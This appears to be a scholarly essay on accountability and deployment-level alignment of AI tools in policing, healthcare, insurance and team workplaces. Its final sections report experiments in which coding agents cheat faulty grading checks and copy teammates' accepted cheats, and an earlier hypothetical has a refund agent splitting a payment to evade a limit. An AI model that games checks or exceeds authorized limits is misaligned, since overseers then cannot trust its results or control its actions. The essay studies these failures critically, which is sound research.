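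Axon answered that Draft One keeps only the final, approved version of a report, as police always have. The company also said that officers remain fully responsible for what they submit and that a permanent log records each use of the program.

The comparison with ordinary report writing is reasonable up to a point, since nobody archives the sentences an officer deletes, but the officer wrote those sentences herself. If a report states that a suspect raised his fist and the video shows him waving, the log can show that the officer used Draft One, but not whether she or the software introduced the error. An officer who had lied could therefore blame the software without anyone being able to refute her, and an honest officer who had overlooked the software's mistake could not prove that the software made it.

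California's Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026, regulates police reports written with AI. If an officer uses AI to write any part of a report, the report must disclose this and name the program, and the officer must sign to verify that she has reviewed it and that the facts are true. The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on.

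The law requires agencies to keep the drafts, and a version of Draft One that discards them doesn't meet this requirement. With the drafts, a department could learn, for instance, that in 60 of 100 reports, officers had changed only the marked gaps. That wouldn't prove carelessness, because the drafts might have been good, but supervisors would know which reports to compare with the video. The law doesn't require anyone to make that comparison.

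### Assistant, arbiter or manager

The term "human in the loop" applies equally well to the emergency doctor, the insurance employee and the police officer, so it does little to distinguish their roles. *From Tool to Agent*, an interview study by Lee and colleagues, draws finer distinctions, separating authority, which belongs to whoever issues the consequential decision, from accountability, which falls on whoever must justify that decision or bear its consequences.

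When AI is an assistant, the worker has both discretion and responsibility. A radiologist may consult software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, but she makes the diagnosis and answers for it. When AI is an arbiter, it makes the decision and a worker has to explain it. A banker whose employer used automated loan approval said of rejected customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." When AI is a manager, it directs the work or makes recommendations that workers need a good reason to refuse. A recruiting director explained that, once the software had recommended someone, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The study's term for a mismatch between what workers decide and what they answer for is accountability-authority asymmetry.

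The table applies these roles to the people who use the three tools.

| Who uses the tool | What the person receives | Who has authority | To whom the person must answer | Closest role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor, Sepsis Watch | A warning by phone | The doctor | Patients, the hospital and possibly a court | Assistant |
| Rapid response nurse, Sepsis Watch | A list of patients to call about | The team that wrote the calling rules | The doctor who asks why the score is high | Manager, with some of an arbiter |
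| Insurance employee, on the company's account | An estimate to share with families | Whoever applies Medicare's criteria | Families and care providers | Assistant |
| Insurance employee, on STAT's account | A number of days to match | Largely the managers who set the goal | Those managers | Manager |
| Police officer, Draft One | A draft narrative | The officer | A supervisor and the court | Assistant |

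The same tool can evidently have different roles for different people, since the doctor received the score as advice and the nurse received it as an instruction. Like the bankers, she had to explain a result that she had not produced, although she had no denial to announce. The role of nH Predict depends on how managers treated employees who disagreed with it, which is disputed and could not be settled by any description of the algorithm.

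Draft One nominally fits the assistant role. Like the recruiting software, it provides a starting point that takes effort to depart from, but an officer who rewrites a paragraph doesn't have to justify the edit to anyone. That could change if her department began measuring how quickly she finished reports.

The study is small, and all the assistants were in healthcare, all the arbiters in finance, and all the managers in scheduling, hiring and similar work. Some of the contrasts might therefore reflect how doctors, bankers and restaurant workers differ in status or training. The Duke case helps separate the effect of role from that of field, because two roles appeared around a single tool in one hospital.

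### Many hands

When a decision turns out badly, the roles help identify who could have prevented it, but often several people could have. If many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to establish who was responsible for what. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who later developed the handoff model with Mulligan, called this the problem of many hands in a 1996 article and described it as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerized society.

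The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and inadequate investigation of the first accidents among the causes. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she ignored them. Any one of these failings might have been harmless without the others. Investigators found it hard to blame a single person, though this does not mean that nobody was at fault.

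According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers accept at least three conditions for responsibility. The person must have had some causal influence on the outcome, been able to foresee the possible consequences, and been free to act otherwise. Suppose, on STAT's account, that an insurance employee ends a patient's stay on day 20 and the patient falls at home. The employee influenced the outcome, and she may have foreseen the danger if she had read the therapist's notes. But her freedom was limited if she would have lost her job for missing the goal. The manager who set the goal had far more freedom but perhaps never saw a patient's name. The employee can therefore argue that the manager was freer to act otherwise, and the manager can argue that the employee was better placed to foresee the harm.

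Some scholars conclude that it is a mistake to look for a responsible individual. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, argue that people and machines in healthcare act jointly and that responsibility arises within the relations between them. They distinguish responsibility, which concerns what someone ought to do in the future, from accountability, which concerns who must answer for what has already happened.

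Their view of responsibility as spread across a network is useful for preventing failures. Duke's team acted on something like it when it set up a monthly committee of doctors, nurses and technical staff to review problems, and agreed that "we built it, we own it". The view is less helpful to a patient who has just lost her nursing-home coverage, because she needs the name of a person or office that can reverse the decision. Kropp and Renner themselves ask to whom a person can appeal in special cases. An organization can share the duty to prevent failures widely and still appoint someone to answer for those that occur.

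Draft One raises a different problem, because the software does some of the writing while the officer remains the only person who answers for it. The preprint *Who Produces?* describes this pattern in software companies, where AI takes over production but can't be held accountable. Unlike a junior officer who helped write a report, the language model can't be called as a witness, so the officer using it must answer for sentences she may only have skimmed.

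### Who absorbs the blame

In a 2019 paper, Elish named this risk the "moral crumple zone", the term that Passi and Singh apply to people who oversee agents. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, damage to the reputation of a person with little control protects the reputation of the automated system. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots received much of the blame, although years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

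A person is in a moral crumple zone only when blamed for an outcome they had little control over. A doctor who examines a patient, rejects a Sepsis Watch warning and is wrong made the decision herself, even if the warning later makes her look worse. If STAT's account is right, the insurance employee is a better example. The defendants in the Minnesota lawsuit, however, are the companies, not individual reviewers. Lawyers have good reason to pursue the party with the money and the documents, so the least powerful person does not always end up with the blame.

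Shubhendra Pal Singhal argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that advanced AI can reverse the pattern. When a developer or regulator says a model has "gone rogue", the model gets the blame, "in explanation if not in law", and the people behind it are overlooked. For example, California's law on frontier AI counts some deception by a model against its developer as a critical safety incident. Singhal objects that this definition leaves out whoever prompted, deployed or configured the model.

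The posts about an AI with a 90% error rate show how easily this happens in public debate. If STAT's report is accurate, people made the most consequential decision when they set the 1% goal. A reader who learned only that the AI was usually wrong might ask for a better algorithm, but managers could hold employees to its forecasts just as strictly.

To include the people who had been left out, Singhal traces a model's conduct to four sources: its training data, people's rankings of its answers, the developer's written principles (the model's "constitution"), and the developer's thresholds for when the model needs additional safeguards. The first three shape the model's judgment.

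Training combines many people's contributions into a single model, which makes the problem of many hands worse. In most institutions, several people look at an important decision, and one can catch another's mistake. If a ranking guideline used in training is skewed, every copy of the model shares the flaw, so a second copy is a poor check on the first.

The scheme fits Draft One's language model better than Sepsis Watch, which nobody trained on a constitution or on rankings of answers. But tracing the sources is still worthwhile for Sepsis Watch. The data came from Duke's own patients, and clinicians reviewed patient charts several times before settling on the 60% threshold, so anyone who thinks the app misses too many patients can ask those clinicians about it. Responsibility can be traced through a model when, as at Duke, the organization puts a person or committee behind each choice.

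Singhal's evidence for the reversal is weaker than his argument. He relies on company frameworks and laws, and doesn't follow an actual incident to see whether investigators blamed the model and looked no further. The two kinds of misplaced blame can also occur together. If the software's first draft of a police report isn't saved, a department can blame the officer for the software's mistake, and an officer can blame the software for her own mistake.

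### Secure or safe

In the same paper, Singhal also asks what companies achieve when they make a model "safe", and answers by distinguishing safety from security. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and a society's values determine what is tolerable. In computing, security commonly means enforcing a policy that separates permitted states of a system from forbidden ones.

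Safety and security differ in who sets the standard. Society judges safety, while the owner of a system writes its security policy. They also differ in scope, since safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who use it, while a security policy often protects a boundary around one component. Safety work can stop, at least for a time, when the remaining risk is tolerable, but security work against an adversary who keeps adapting has no natural end. In Singhal's example, a gun in a locked cabinet is secure, but a society is safe only if people don't fire guns at one another, which also takes laws, training and norms.

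Draft One could be secure in this sense and still contribute to an injustice. Even if only authorized officers could open the program, no recordings leaked, and the model never strayed from the transcript, a man could face charges because the draft omitted that his hands were empty and the officer did not add it.

Singhal applies the distinction to leading AI companies' frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities. The companies write the thresholds, test mainly whether a model stays within its limits, and decide for themselves whether their safeguards are adequate. By his definitions, this is mostly security. He calls presenting it as safety the "conscience fallacy", the belief that a system is safe because someone has installed a conscience in its most visible component.

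Singhal considers the strongest objection to be that the frameworks already assess the risks of deployment and the harm that may remain, and assign duties to the organization, so it is reasonable for them to begin with what a model can do. He accepts this starting point and agrees that safeguards on the model are necessary. But he replies that the developer still chooses which risks to count, sets the thresholds and approves its own precautions, so the party whose conduct is in question decides how much risk the public should bear.

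The reply is persuasive but gives up part of the original argument. If the frameworks assign duties to named teams, people have not disappeared from them. The remaining complaint is about who judges whether those teams did enough. Outside auditors or a regulator could address that without a theory of where a model's conscience comes from. Singhal's claim is about what the frameworks should be called, so he also leaves open whether they reduce harm in practice.

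His most useful proposal is that incident reports should record who decided as well as what the model did. For a patient sent home on day 20, a report on the model alone would include the forecast and perhaps its margin of error. A report that also covered who decided would have to name the person who ended the stay, the manager who set the goal, and anyone with the authority to make an exception.

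## When a shift of agency is an alignment failure

To say that a shift of agency went wrong, an investigator needs a standard to compare it with, because an incident report can name everyone who made a decision without showing that anyone decided badly. When the technologists at Barley's Suburban hospital took over routine scanning decisions from the radiologists, few people would have called that shift a failure. The standard could be what the deployer (the organization using the agent) authorized, the organization's purpose, or what workers and other affected people could reasonably accept. These standards can lead to opposite verdicts on the same facts.

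### What the deployer authorized

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economic theory of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency to AI agents. "Agency" here has its legal meaning, a relationship in which one party, the principal, has another, the agent, act on its behalf. The economic theory studies the problems that arise because the principal usually knows less than the agent about what the agent is doing. Under the common law, an agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done.

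Authority in this sense can be narrower than what the software permits. Suppose a refund desk manager tells the agent to pay no more than $200 per refund, and the payment software blocks any larger payment. If the agent pays a $300 refund in two payments of $150, both go through, but the manager would not think she had authorized them.

*Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes the term "delegation fidelity" for how closely users think an AI's behavior matched the "delegation contract" they believe they set. The contract covers goals, constraints, permissions and remedies. According to the article, fidelity is higher when the contract is specific, the system's abilities suit the context, its governance is visible, and users can recover from mistakes. These conditions should make people less likely to choose an unsuitable agent, and the agent less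 likely to depart from their wishes while nobody is watching.

Delegation fidelity is a perception. It may help predict whether people will keep using an agent or complain about it, but it is weak evidence that the agent stayed within its authority. A manager who never looks at the payment log will report high fidelity despite the split payments. If she has forgotten that she raised the limit to $400, she will report low fidelity after an authorized $300 payment. An investigator needs the dated instructions and the log as well as her opinion.

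Authorization can also go out of date. Holmström (2026) recommends that organizations monitor delegated authority continuously and renegotiate it from time to time as models, tools and work practices change.

The main limitation of this standard is that it depends only on the deployer's wishes. An agent could follow those wishes perfectly and still harm a clerk or a customer, neither of whom authorized anything.

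### Purposes and reasonable acceptance

An investigator can criticize the deployer's own instructions on the basis of the organization's purpose. If part of the shop's purpose is to honor its terms of sale, an agent that refuses "opened" goods only because the analyst wrote that word by mistake fails that purpose, even though it follows its instructions.

But organizations have several purposes, and managers usually decide which ones count. Whittle and Spicer (2008), in *Is Actor Network Theory Critique?*, argue that a critical study of organizations should examine more than whether means serve given ends, because that question reinforces existing power relations. They think organizational research based on ANT describes well how people and things come to work together but is poorly equipped to challenge domination. An investigator who accepted "faster refunds" as the desk's whole purpose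 would have the same difficulty, because she could not object if the shop sped up refunds by making the clerk worse off.

Asking what people could reasonably accept means considering the clerk and the customer again. This resembles the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that conduct is wrong when people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. An investigator applying this test would compare the strongest complaint against the arrangement with the strongest complaint against each realistic alternative. This doesn't give everyone a veto. For example, a clerk who used her discretion to refuse customers she disliked cannot reasonably object to losing it.

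This standard is the hardest to apply consistently. Two investigators could probably agree on whether a payment exceeded $200, but might disagree for a long time about whether a complaint was reasonable.

### Four cases that divide the standards

The first case in the table is the one P4 described in Team Agent's chat. The others are hypothetical changes at the refund desk.

| Case | Did the deployer authorize it? | Did it serve the organization's purpose? | Could the people affected reasonably accept it? |
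|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reacts to calls for help, and colleagues stop answering them | Yes, if the team let the agent react to messages | No | No, since turning the reactions off would cost little |
| The manager forbids the clerk to overrule the agent, so that all customers get the same treatment | Yes | Yes, if the purpose is consistency | Doubtful, if the clerk must still answer to customers for the refusals |
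| The supervisor starts signing large refunds without reading the files, and errors fall from 5 to 2 a week | No | Yes, for now | Probably, unless the shop tells customers that a supervisor read their file |
| Staff sign a software agreement without noticing a line that lets the agent send managers a weekly list of each clerk's mistakes | Yes | Perhaps | Probably not |

Under the authorization standard, only the supervisor's case counts as a failure, though the results improved. An organization that checked only whether its agents and staff stayed within authorized limits would investigate the supervisor and overlook the employee who got no help.

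Yet the manager has good reason to care that the supervisor stopped reading. Agency law lets a principal approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which is called ratification, but the approval generally binds her only if she knew the important facts. If the manager knew that the agent was in effect deciding the large refunds, she could choose to let it continue. If she saw only the lower error rate, she would be approving a result without knowing that the shop had lost a safeguard. The shift could serve the shop's purpose for months, until a model update raised the errors to 10 a week and nobody was reading the files to notice.

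The ban on overruling the agent is harder to judge because the manager may have a good reason for it. Perhaps the clerk used to make exceptions for customers who argued, while quieter customers with the same claim got nothing. In that case, the clerk has a weak complaint if she has only lost discretion, but a stronger one if angry customers still demand that she justify refusals she cannot change. The manager could address that by telling customers who can make exceptions.

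In the last case, the signatures are evidence that the staff had a chance to object, but not that anyone accepted the weekly list. Similarly, P2 objected to Team Agent's private messages despite being listed among the people who had agreed. The investigator should ask whether the clerks would have had good reason to refuse if they had known. If the unnoticed line had only changed the format of meeting invitations, their ignorance would hardly matter.

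A clearer agreement might not be enough. Abdu and colleagues conclude from the census dispute that outsiders need more than documents to take a meaningful part in technical decisions, and that communities also need people they trust with the expertise to interpret those documents. For the clerks, this could be a union representative who understands what the agent records.

### Winner's objection

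None of these standards comes from tracing. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1991), the political theorist Langdon Winner complained that social constructivist studies of technology lacked such standards. These studies explain technologies by the negotiations among the groups that develop them.

Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* divides Winner's complaint into four criticisms. Social constructivists study how people make a technology but tend to neglect its consequences. They study the groups that shaped it but miss those that had no chance to. They overlook deeper cultural causes, and they avoid moral and political judgment. Winner was mainly criticizing a branch of the field other than ANT, but Brey thinks most of the criticisms apply to ANT too.

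Researchers doing this kind of study at the refund desk might record that the manager considers the agent a success and the clerk considers it a failure, then explain how the manager's version prevailed, but they would not determine who was right. Many social constructivists stay neutral on principle because they believe analysts have no independent way to check the competing claims.

Brey replies that most of Winner's criticisms concern the scope of these studies, and that a narrow scope doesn't make their method unsound. Akrich's concept of a script, for instance, can reveal whom a design excludes or disadvantages. An evaluator can start from that finding, provided they give up neutrality. Brey defends tracing well, but concedes that the evaluation needs a standard from elsewhere.

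The sociologist Wiebe Bijker hoped that description could have good political effects without such a standard. If people learned that a technology could have turned out differently, they might demand more control over it. Bijker admitted that the same knowledge could help those already in power, and Brey cites examples collected by Sheila Jasanoff in which it did. A detailed trace of an AI agent could be misused in the same way. A company that had wrongly refused refunds might point to the long list of people involved to argue that it was not to blame.

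*The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design* answers Winner more directly, because Mulligan and Nissenbaum designed the handoff model to evaluate systems ethically and politically. An analyst compares the values a system served before a component changed with those it serves afterwards. At the refund desk, customers gain speed and consistency but lose the chance to explain themselves to a person. The comparison makes the loss harder to overlook, but the analyst still has to judge whether the gains justify it.

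### Star's question

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star objected to the point of view from which ANT's proponents described networks. She illustrated the problem in an essay in Law's *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). Star, who was allergic to onions, ordered a hamburger without them at McDonald's and waited 45 minutes while everyone around her got their food almost immediately. Months later, she waited half an hour at another branch. After that she ordered the standard hamburger and scraped off the onions with a plastic knife.

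McDonald's is a stable and efficient network from the company's perspective, but it ran smoothly with Star as a customer only because she did extra work that no one recorded. Star wrote that "a stabilized network is only stable for some," and she wanted analysts to begin by asking who benefits.

Star made the same point about Latour's door-closer. Latour had written that it worked well if one set aside maintenance and the few groups it discriminated against. Star replied that there was no analytic reason to set them aside. Latour did describe the people the closer kept out, and Star acknowledged his answer that treating people and things alike in a description did not mean ignoring who had access. She objects mainly to where an account starts. Accounts of Louis Pasteur's success that start with Pasteur, for example, tend to credit him with the work of technicians, secretaries and wives.

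There is also a practical reason to start with people at the margins. UC Santa Cruz's *The State of Science and Justice* (2011), an account of a conference in Star's honor, reports a talk by her partner and collaborator Geoffrey Bowker. He described her commitment to following marginalized and silenced people, whose lives often show better than others' how work actually gets done. The refund desk's weekly statistics show 850 requests that the agent settled, but they omit work and losses that an investigator will find by starting with a customer who gave up, or with the clerk who coaches callers to get past the agent.

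These people can be wrong, even though the investigation starts with them. Brey suggests that analysts who want to do political work should side with less privileged groups, but some customers who complain about a refused refund did break the kettle themselves. Star says it would be silly for restaurants to make special arrangements for the few people with onion allergies, and she warns against the illusion that a system can become flexible enough to suit everyone. An investigator who finds a hidden burden therefore has to weigh it against the burden that removing it would put on others before calling it an alignment failure.

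### Alignment or bad management

A critic could accept all of this and still say it has nothing to do with alignment. In the narrow sense, an AI system is misaligned when it pursues something its designers or users did not intend. That definition is useful because engineers who use it know to check the model's training and instructions. When a supervisor stops reading files, there may be nothing wrong with either. If "alignment failure" covers every harmful arrangement that includes an AI, the term no longer distinguishes misalignment from bad management, and a manager could use it to disguise her own decision as a technical fault.

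Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, defend a wider use of the word. They define deployment-level alignment in terms of the properties of a system that uses a model within a workflow, under policy, oversight and organizational constraints. To show why it differs from the alignment of a model, they describe two clinical tools that use the same model. One passes on a question about a drug interaction and returns the model's first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. They write the general relation as

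B = f(M, S, C),

where B is the deployed behavior, M the model, S the scaffold (its prompt, memory, tools and interface) and C the context, including the users and the oversight. The two tools have the same M but a different S, so their B differs. A test that examines only M has to give both the same score.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't resolve the critic's objection. It shows that testing the model can't settle whether a deployment is aligned, but it doesn't establish what should count as an alignment failure. Since C includes oversight, a hospital that halved its nursing staff would also change B. A further restriction is needed so that understaffing doesn't count as an alignment problem.

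### A working test

A workable rule is to call a breach of one of the three standards a deployment-level alignment failure only if it depends on the AI's conduct or presence and persists even though the model behaves as specified.

Suppose customers wait two weeks for refunds because the shop employs one clerk to do the work of three. If they would wait just as long without the agent, the case fails the first condition and is ordinary bad management. This condition applies Latour's absence test, so the investigator should compare the agent with the arrangement it replaced, or with one the shop seriously considered. The agent does not have to be the only cause, but it must make a difference. For example, the nH Predict algorithm hardly mattered if managers would have enforced a printed table of average stays as strictly as they enforced its estimates in STAT's disputed account, which is possible.

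The word "presence" is necessary because an agent can contribute to a failure through how people respond to it. The supervisor stopped reading the files because each one came with a recommendation. The weekly list of mistakes also meets the first condition. Managers could have compiled it by hand, but if that would have taken days, they probably never did. By contrast, the manager could have sent a memo forbidding the clerk to make exceptions years before the agent was deployed. Unless the agent made that rule enforceable, the critic is right to call it a management decision.

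The second condition separates deployment-level failures from faults in the model. An agent that splits a payment to get around a limit has departed from its instructions, and a tester could look for that before the shop deploys it. An agent that refuses "opened" goods is following its instructions, so a more obedient model would also refuse customers who only opened the box.

Older automation could also meet the test's two conditions. A simple program that checked for the word "opened" would have produced the same refusals, and the regulator that cut off the current in Akrich's solar kits failed its users in a comparable way. The conditions distinguish a deployment-level failure from bad management, but they don't identify anything unique to AI. That limitation is acceptable for finding conflicts that a test of the model would miss, but less so for explaining what is new about AI agents.

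"As specified" can also be vague. If the specification is the analyst's instructions, the agent that reacted to calls for help probably complied with it. If it includes a broad value such as care, as OpenAI's Model Spec does, one could argue that a caring agent would have noticed that the person still needed help. The same episode would then count as a fault in the model. A developer could therefore move failures from one category to the other by rewriting its principles, even if nothing changed in the workplace. To prevent this, investigators should quote the wording in force at the time and explain which part they think the model followed or broke.

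## What field tracing finds and what model tests find

By definition, a deployment-level failure persists even though the model behaves as specified, so a test of the model's behavior should miss it. It is less clear how often such failures occur, or whether finding them takes months of fieldwork or just a better test. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that model tests can never establish how a deployed system will behave. The documented deployments suggest how far fieldwork can make up for that limitation.

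### One model, several clinical tools

Vishwarupe and colleagues use the formula B = f(M, S, C), in which deployed behavior B depends on the model M, the scaffold S and the context C. Their two clinical tools share a model but behave differently when deployed. Because one model score can't yield two different behaviors, B can't be identified from M unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

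Four conversations illustrate the effect of the scaffold. In each, someone who takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, asks whether it is safe to add a potassium supplement. Lisinopril makes the body retain potassium, so a supplement could raise potassium to a dangerous level. Without special instructions, the model advises caution and tells the user not to start on their own. When instructed to clarify first, it asks about the dose, kidney disease and recent blood tests. When told there have been no recent tests, it advises waiting for one. When instructed to help the user check the answer, it lists its assumptions, names a suitable blood test and explains when its advice would be wrong.

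All of these answers recommend caution, and a test of medical accuracy alone might score them equally. But the last one gives the patient something specific to raise with her doctor. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want researchers to say which level their evidence comes from: the trained model, its responses to fixed questions, its behavior over a whole interaction, or its deployment in an organization. For the refund desk, "the model states the returns policy correctly" is a claim about responses, while "customers can find out why the shop refused them" is a claim about deployment.

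### What 16 benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues recruited two outside coders to examine the documentation of 16 well-known benchmarks. The coders scored each one 0, 1 or 2 on eight dimensions, such as whether it measures how a model handles an unclear request or remembers a user's circumstances. They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores.

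None of the 16 benchmarks received any credit for measuring whether a model helps users check its output. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a company's policies, received even partial credit for measuring users' control over how the model reaches an answer. Benchmarks that used realistic data did not always test models realistically. WildBench, for example, draws on more than a million real conversations but scores a single response against a checklist.

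The overall zero for checking depended on one ruling. One coder gave a benchmark called HELM partial credit for its measures of explanation, the other objected that these serve researchers rather than users, and the final score was 0. Vishwarupe and colleagues also chose which benchmarks to include, and some, such as the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, were ones nobody would expect to measure help with checking. The audit is good evidence of a gap in popular public benchmarks, but it doesn't show that a laboratory test could never fill it, and the team's next study came close.

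### One instruction, three models

In that study, three models each responded to 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out information that the model needed. Coders who did not know which instructions the model had received rated each transcript from 0 to 2 for how well it helped the user check the answer. The table gives the averages for the 12 incomplete questions.

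| Model | No special instructions | Clarify first | Propose a plan and wait | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The instruction to help users check greatly improved Claude's performance, giving it the top score on all 12 questions, but didn't change GPT-4o's average. Llama scored highest without special instructions, although its differences were not statistically significant. A hospital that writes a good instruction for one model therefore can't assume it will work with another supplier's model.

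GPT-4o's flat result needs to be replicated. The four lisinopril conversations also came from GPT-4o, and in those the instruction to help the user check produced an answer that Vishwarupe and colleagues rate as a 2. In the blinded test, an average of 0.33 over 12 transcripts means four points in total, so at most two transcripts scored 2. The published conversation may be unusually good, or the two setups may have differed.

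A high score also does not mean the help was useful. Three of the 15 questions already contained all the necessary information, and Claude's average rating for helping users check was almost the same on these (0.75) as on the incomplete ones (0.79). No patient or lawyer tried to check anything, so the ratings don't show what a reader could do with the help the text offered.

### What the argument leaves open

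The formula shows that the scaffold and the context can change behavior, but not by how much in practice. The 180 transcripts provide some evidence about scaffolds, but only about written instructions, not memory, tools or permissions. They provide no evidence about context because Vishwarupe and colleagues did not vary the users, the workplace or the oversight. Field researchers know most about context, so the case for fieldwork depends on the least tested part of the formula.

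The problem they describe also has a less expensive remedy than fieldwork. If the trouble is that testers examine M alone, they can test M and S together, as this study did, and use simulated users in place of C.

The formula also implies a limit on field studies. Someone who spends six months with a team observes B for one model, one scaffold and one workplace. If the agent annoys people, the observer can't tell from B alone whether another model would have annoyed them less.

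Deployment can make a model better as well as worse. Claude scored 0.42 without special instructions and 2.00 with the right ones. A payment limit can likewise make a careless refund agent safer than any test of its model would suggest. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore overstate one point when they say that evidence from a lower level gives an upper bound for claims about a higher one.

They also consider the objection that companies already measure deployed systems through usage data. They reply that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system achieves the company's goals, but not whether it supports its users' goals. That is true of those measures, but companies can log other things. For example, Anthropic's records from ordinary use show how often people approve an agent's actions, which bears on human oversight.

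### Seven failures and four methods

The table compares four ways of finding the failures in the earlier cases. A model test scores the model's output on set tasks. A simulated workplace test adds the scaffold, along with people or other agents, in a setting researchers built. Usage data are records of real use, and a field study relies on observation or interviews. Researchers' findings are in plain text, and inferences about what a method could have found are in italics.

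| Failure | Model test | Simulated workplace test | Usage data | Field study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues stop answering calls for help once Team Agent reacts | *Invisible* | *Could find, if the colleagues have worked together before* | *Could find, by switching reactions off at random* | Found, in one person's account |
| Team Agent reports old drafts as errors | *Could find, with a folder of mixed drafts* | *Could find* | *Could find, from comments that people dismissed* | Found |
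| Team Agent messages someone who doesn't remember agreeing to it | *Invisible* | *Invisible* | *Could find, if a record shows who agreed* | Found, but not the cause |
| Claude Code users approve dangerous commands | *Invisible* | Found, with 1,053 paid testers | Found in part, from a 93% approval rate | Found in part, from users who admitted skimming |
| Sepsis warnings wait while nurses choose a good time to call | *Invisible* | *Could find, with working nurses and doctors* | *Could find, from the times of warnings and calls* | Found |
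| Managers hold insurance staff to nH Predict's forecast (disputed) | *Invisible* | *Could find, if testers knew about the goal* | *Could find, from stays that end on the projected day* | *Could find, if staff spoke freely* |
| A police officer overlooks an error in Draft One's text (hypothetical) | *Could find the error, but not the oversight* | *Could find, with planted errors* | *Invisible while the drafts disappear* | *Could find, in a few reports* |

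A model test would miss five of the seven failures because they lie in what people do after the model produces its output. This count is weak evidence about deployments in general, since most of these cases became known because a researcher or journalist was already interested in the people involved. A table built from failures found in a developer's safety tests would probably make fieldwork look much worse.

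Usage data could reveal five of the seven, at least in part, and often with less effort than interviews. Detecting the other two from data depends on whether someone kept a record. If nobody recorded who had agreed to private messages, an investigator can learn of the problem only by asking the person who received one.

The entries for simulated tests are the most generous because they were written with hindsight. A tester can simulate a team in which someone waits for help, but would have had little reason to before P4's interview. Qadri and colleagues also report that Team Agent mistook lively debates for conflicts and proposed meetings to settle them, which would have been hard to anticipate. P13 pointed out that colleagues then had to turn down a meeting with each other that neither had wanted. A tester who read only the agent's message might have marked it as helpful.

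Most experiments on AI teammates also leave out the history that made these episodes awkward. According to Qadri and colleagues, researchers usually bring strangers together for a short task in a video game, a flight simulator or a text-based exercise. Strangers have no habit of answering one another's calls for help, so an agent can't disrupt it.

### Weak approval, measured without ethnography

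The best evidence against relying on fieldwork comes from how people approve coding agents' actions. When an agent proposes a dangerous command, the person who is supposed to stop it may let it through. The most informative numbers on this came from Anthropic's usage data and its experiment with paid testers, who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, even though a tracing study should be good at finding this kind of organizational failure. Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed users, and heard from some who skimmed or approved by default, but self-reports could not show how many dangerous commands got through.

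An ethnographer would have struggled to measure how often developers stop dangerous commands. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day and 5 in every 1,000 concern a dangerous command. Over 20 working days, an observer would see 2,000 prompts, about 10 of them dangerous. If the developer was as attentive as Anthropic's testers, she would stop one or two of the 10, which is too few to estimate a rate. The observer would also have to recognize each dangerous command and decide whether to intervene. The experiment included more than a thousand dangerous commands, and none of them ran.

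Experiments can also detect the effects of a group on an agent when no people are present. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Most agents received a programming problem with a faulty check that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code and fail, while a dishonest one could write code to fool the check, which its instructions forbade.

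When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams whose members could read a shared record of one another's submissions. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record showed only honest work.

Vaid then varied the instructions and the record. With an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they were told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions lacked that sentence. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, so a manager reading its log would have seen nearly perfect enforcement. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats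 cheated anyway.

Testing one agent at a time would badly underestimate how often a team of them cheats, and it took an experiment, not an ethnography, to reveal this. The results also depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem reached 30% in three rounds, while none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

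Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with one faulty check. The results therefore don't show how often a cheat arises and spreads in a company's team of agents. Measuring that would require studying real teams, either through their logs or in person.

### Finding a question and measuring its answer

A sensible division of labor would have field researchers find out what goes wrong and experimenters measure how often. P4's account of unanswered calls for help would be a good one to test, since the company could switch off the agent's reactions to a random half of requests. At the usual 5% significance level, the test would need about 80 requests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% answered to 60%. A single busy team might produce that many in a few months. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% would require nearly 1,100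 requests in each half, and probably all 20 teams.

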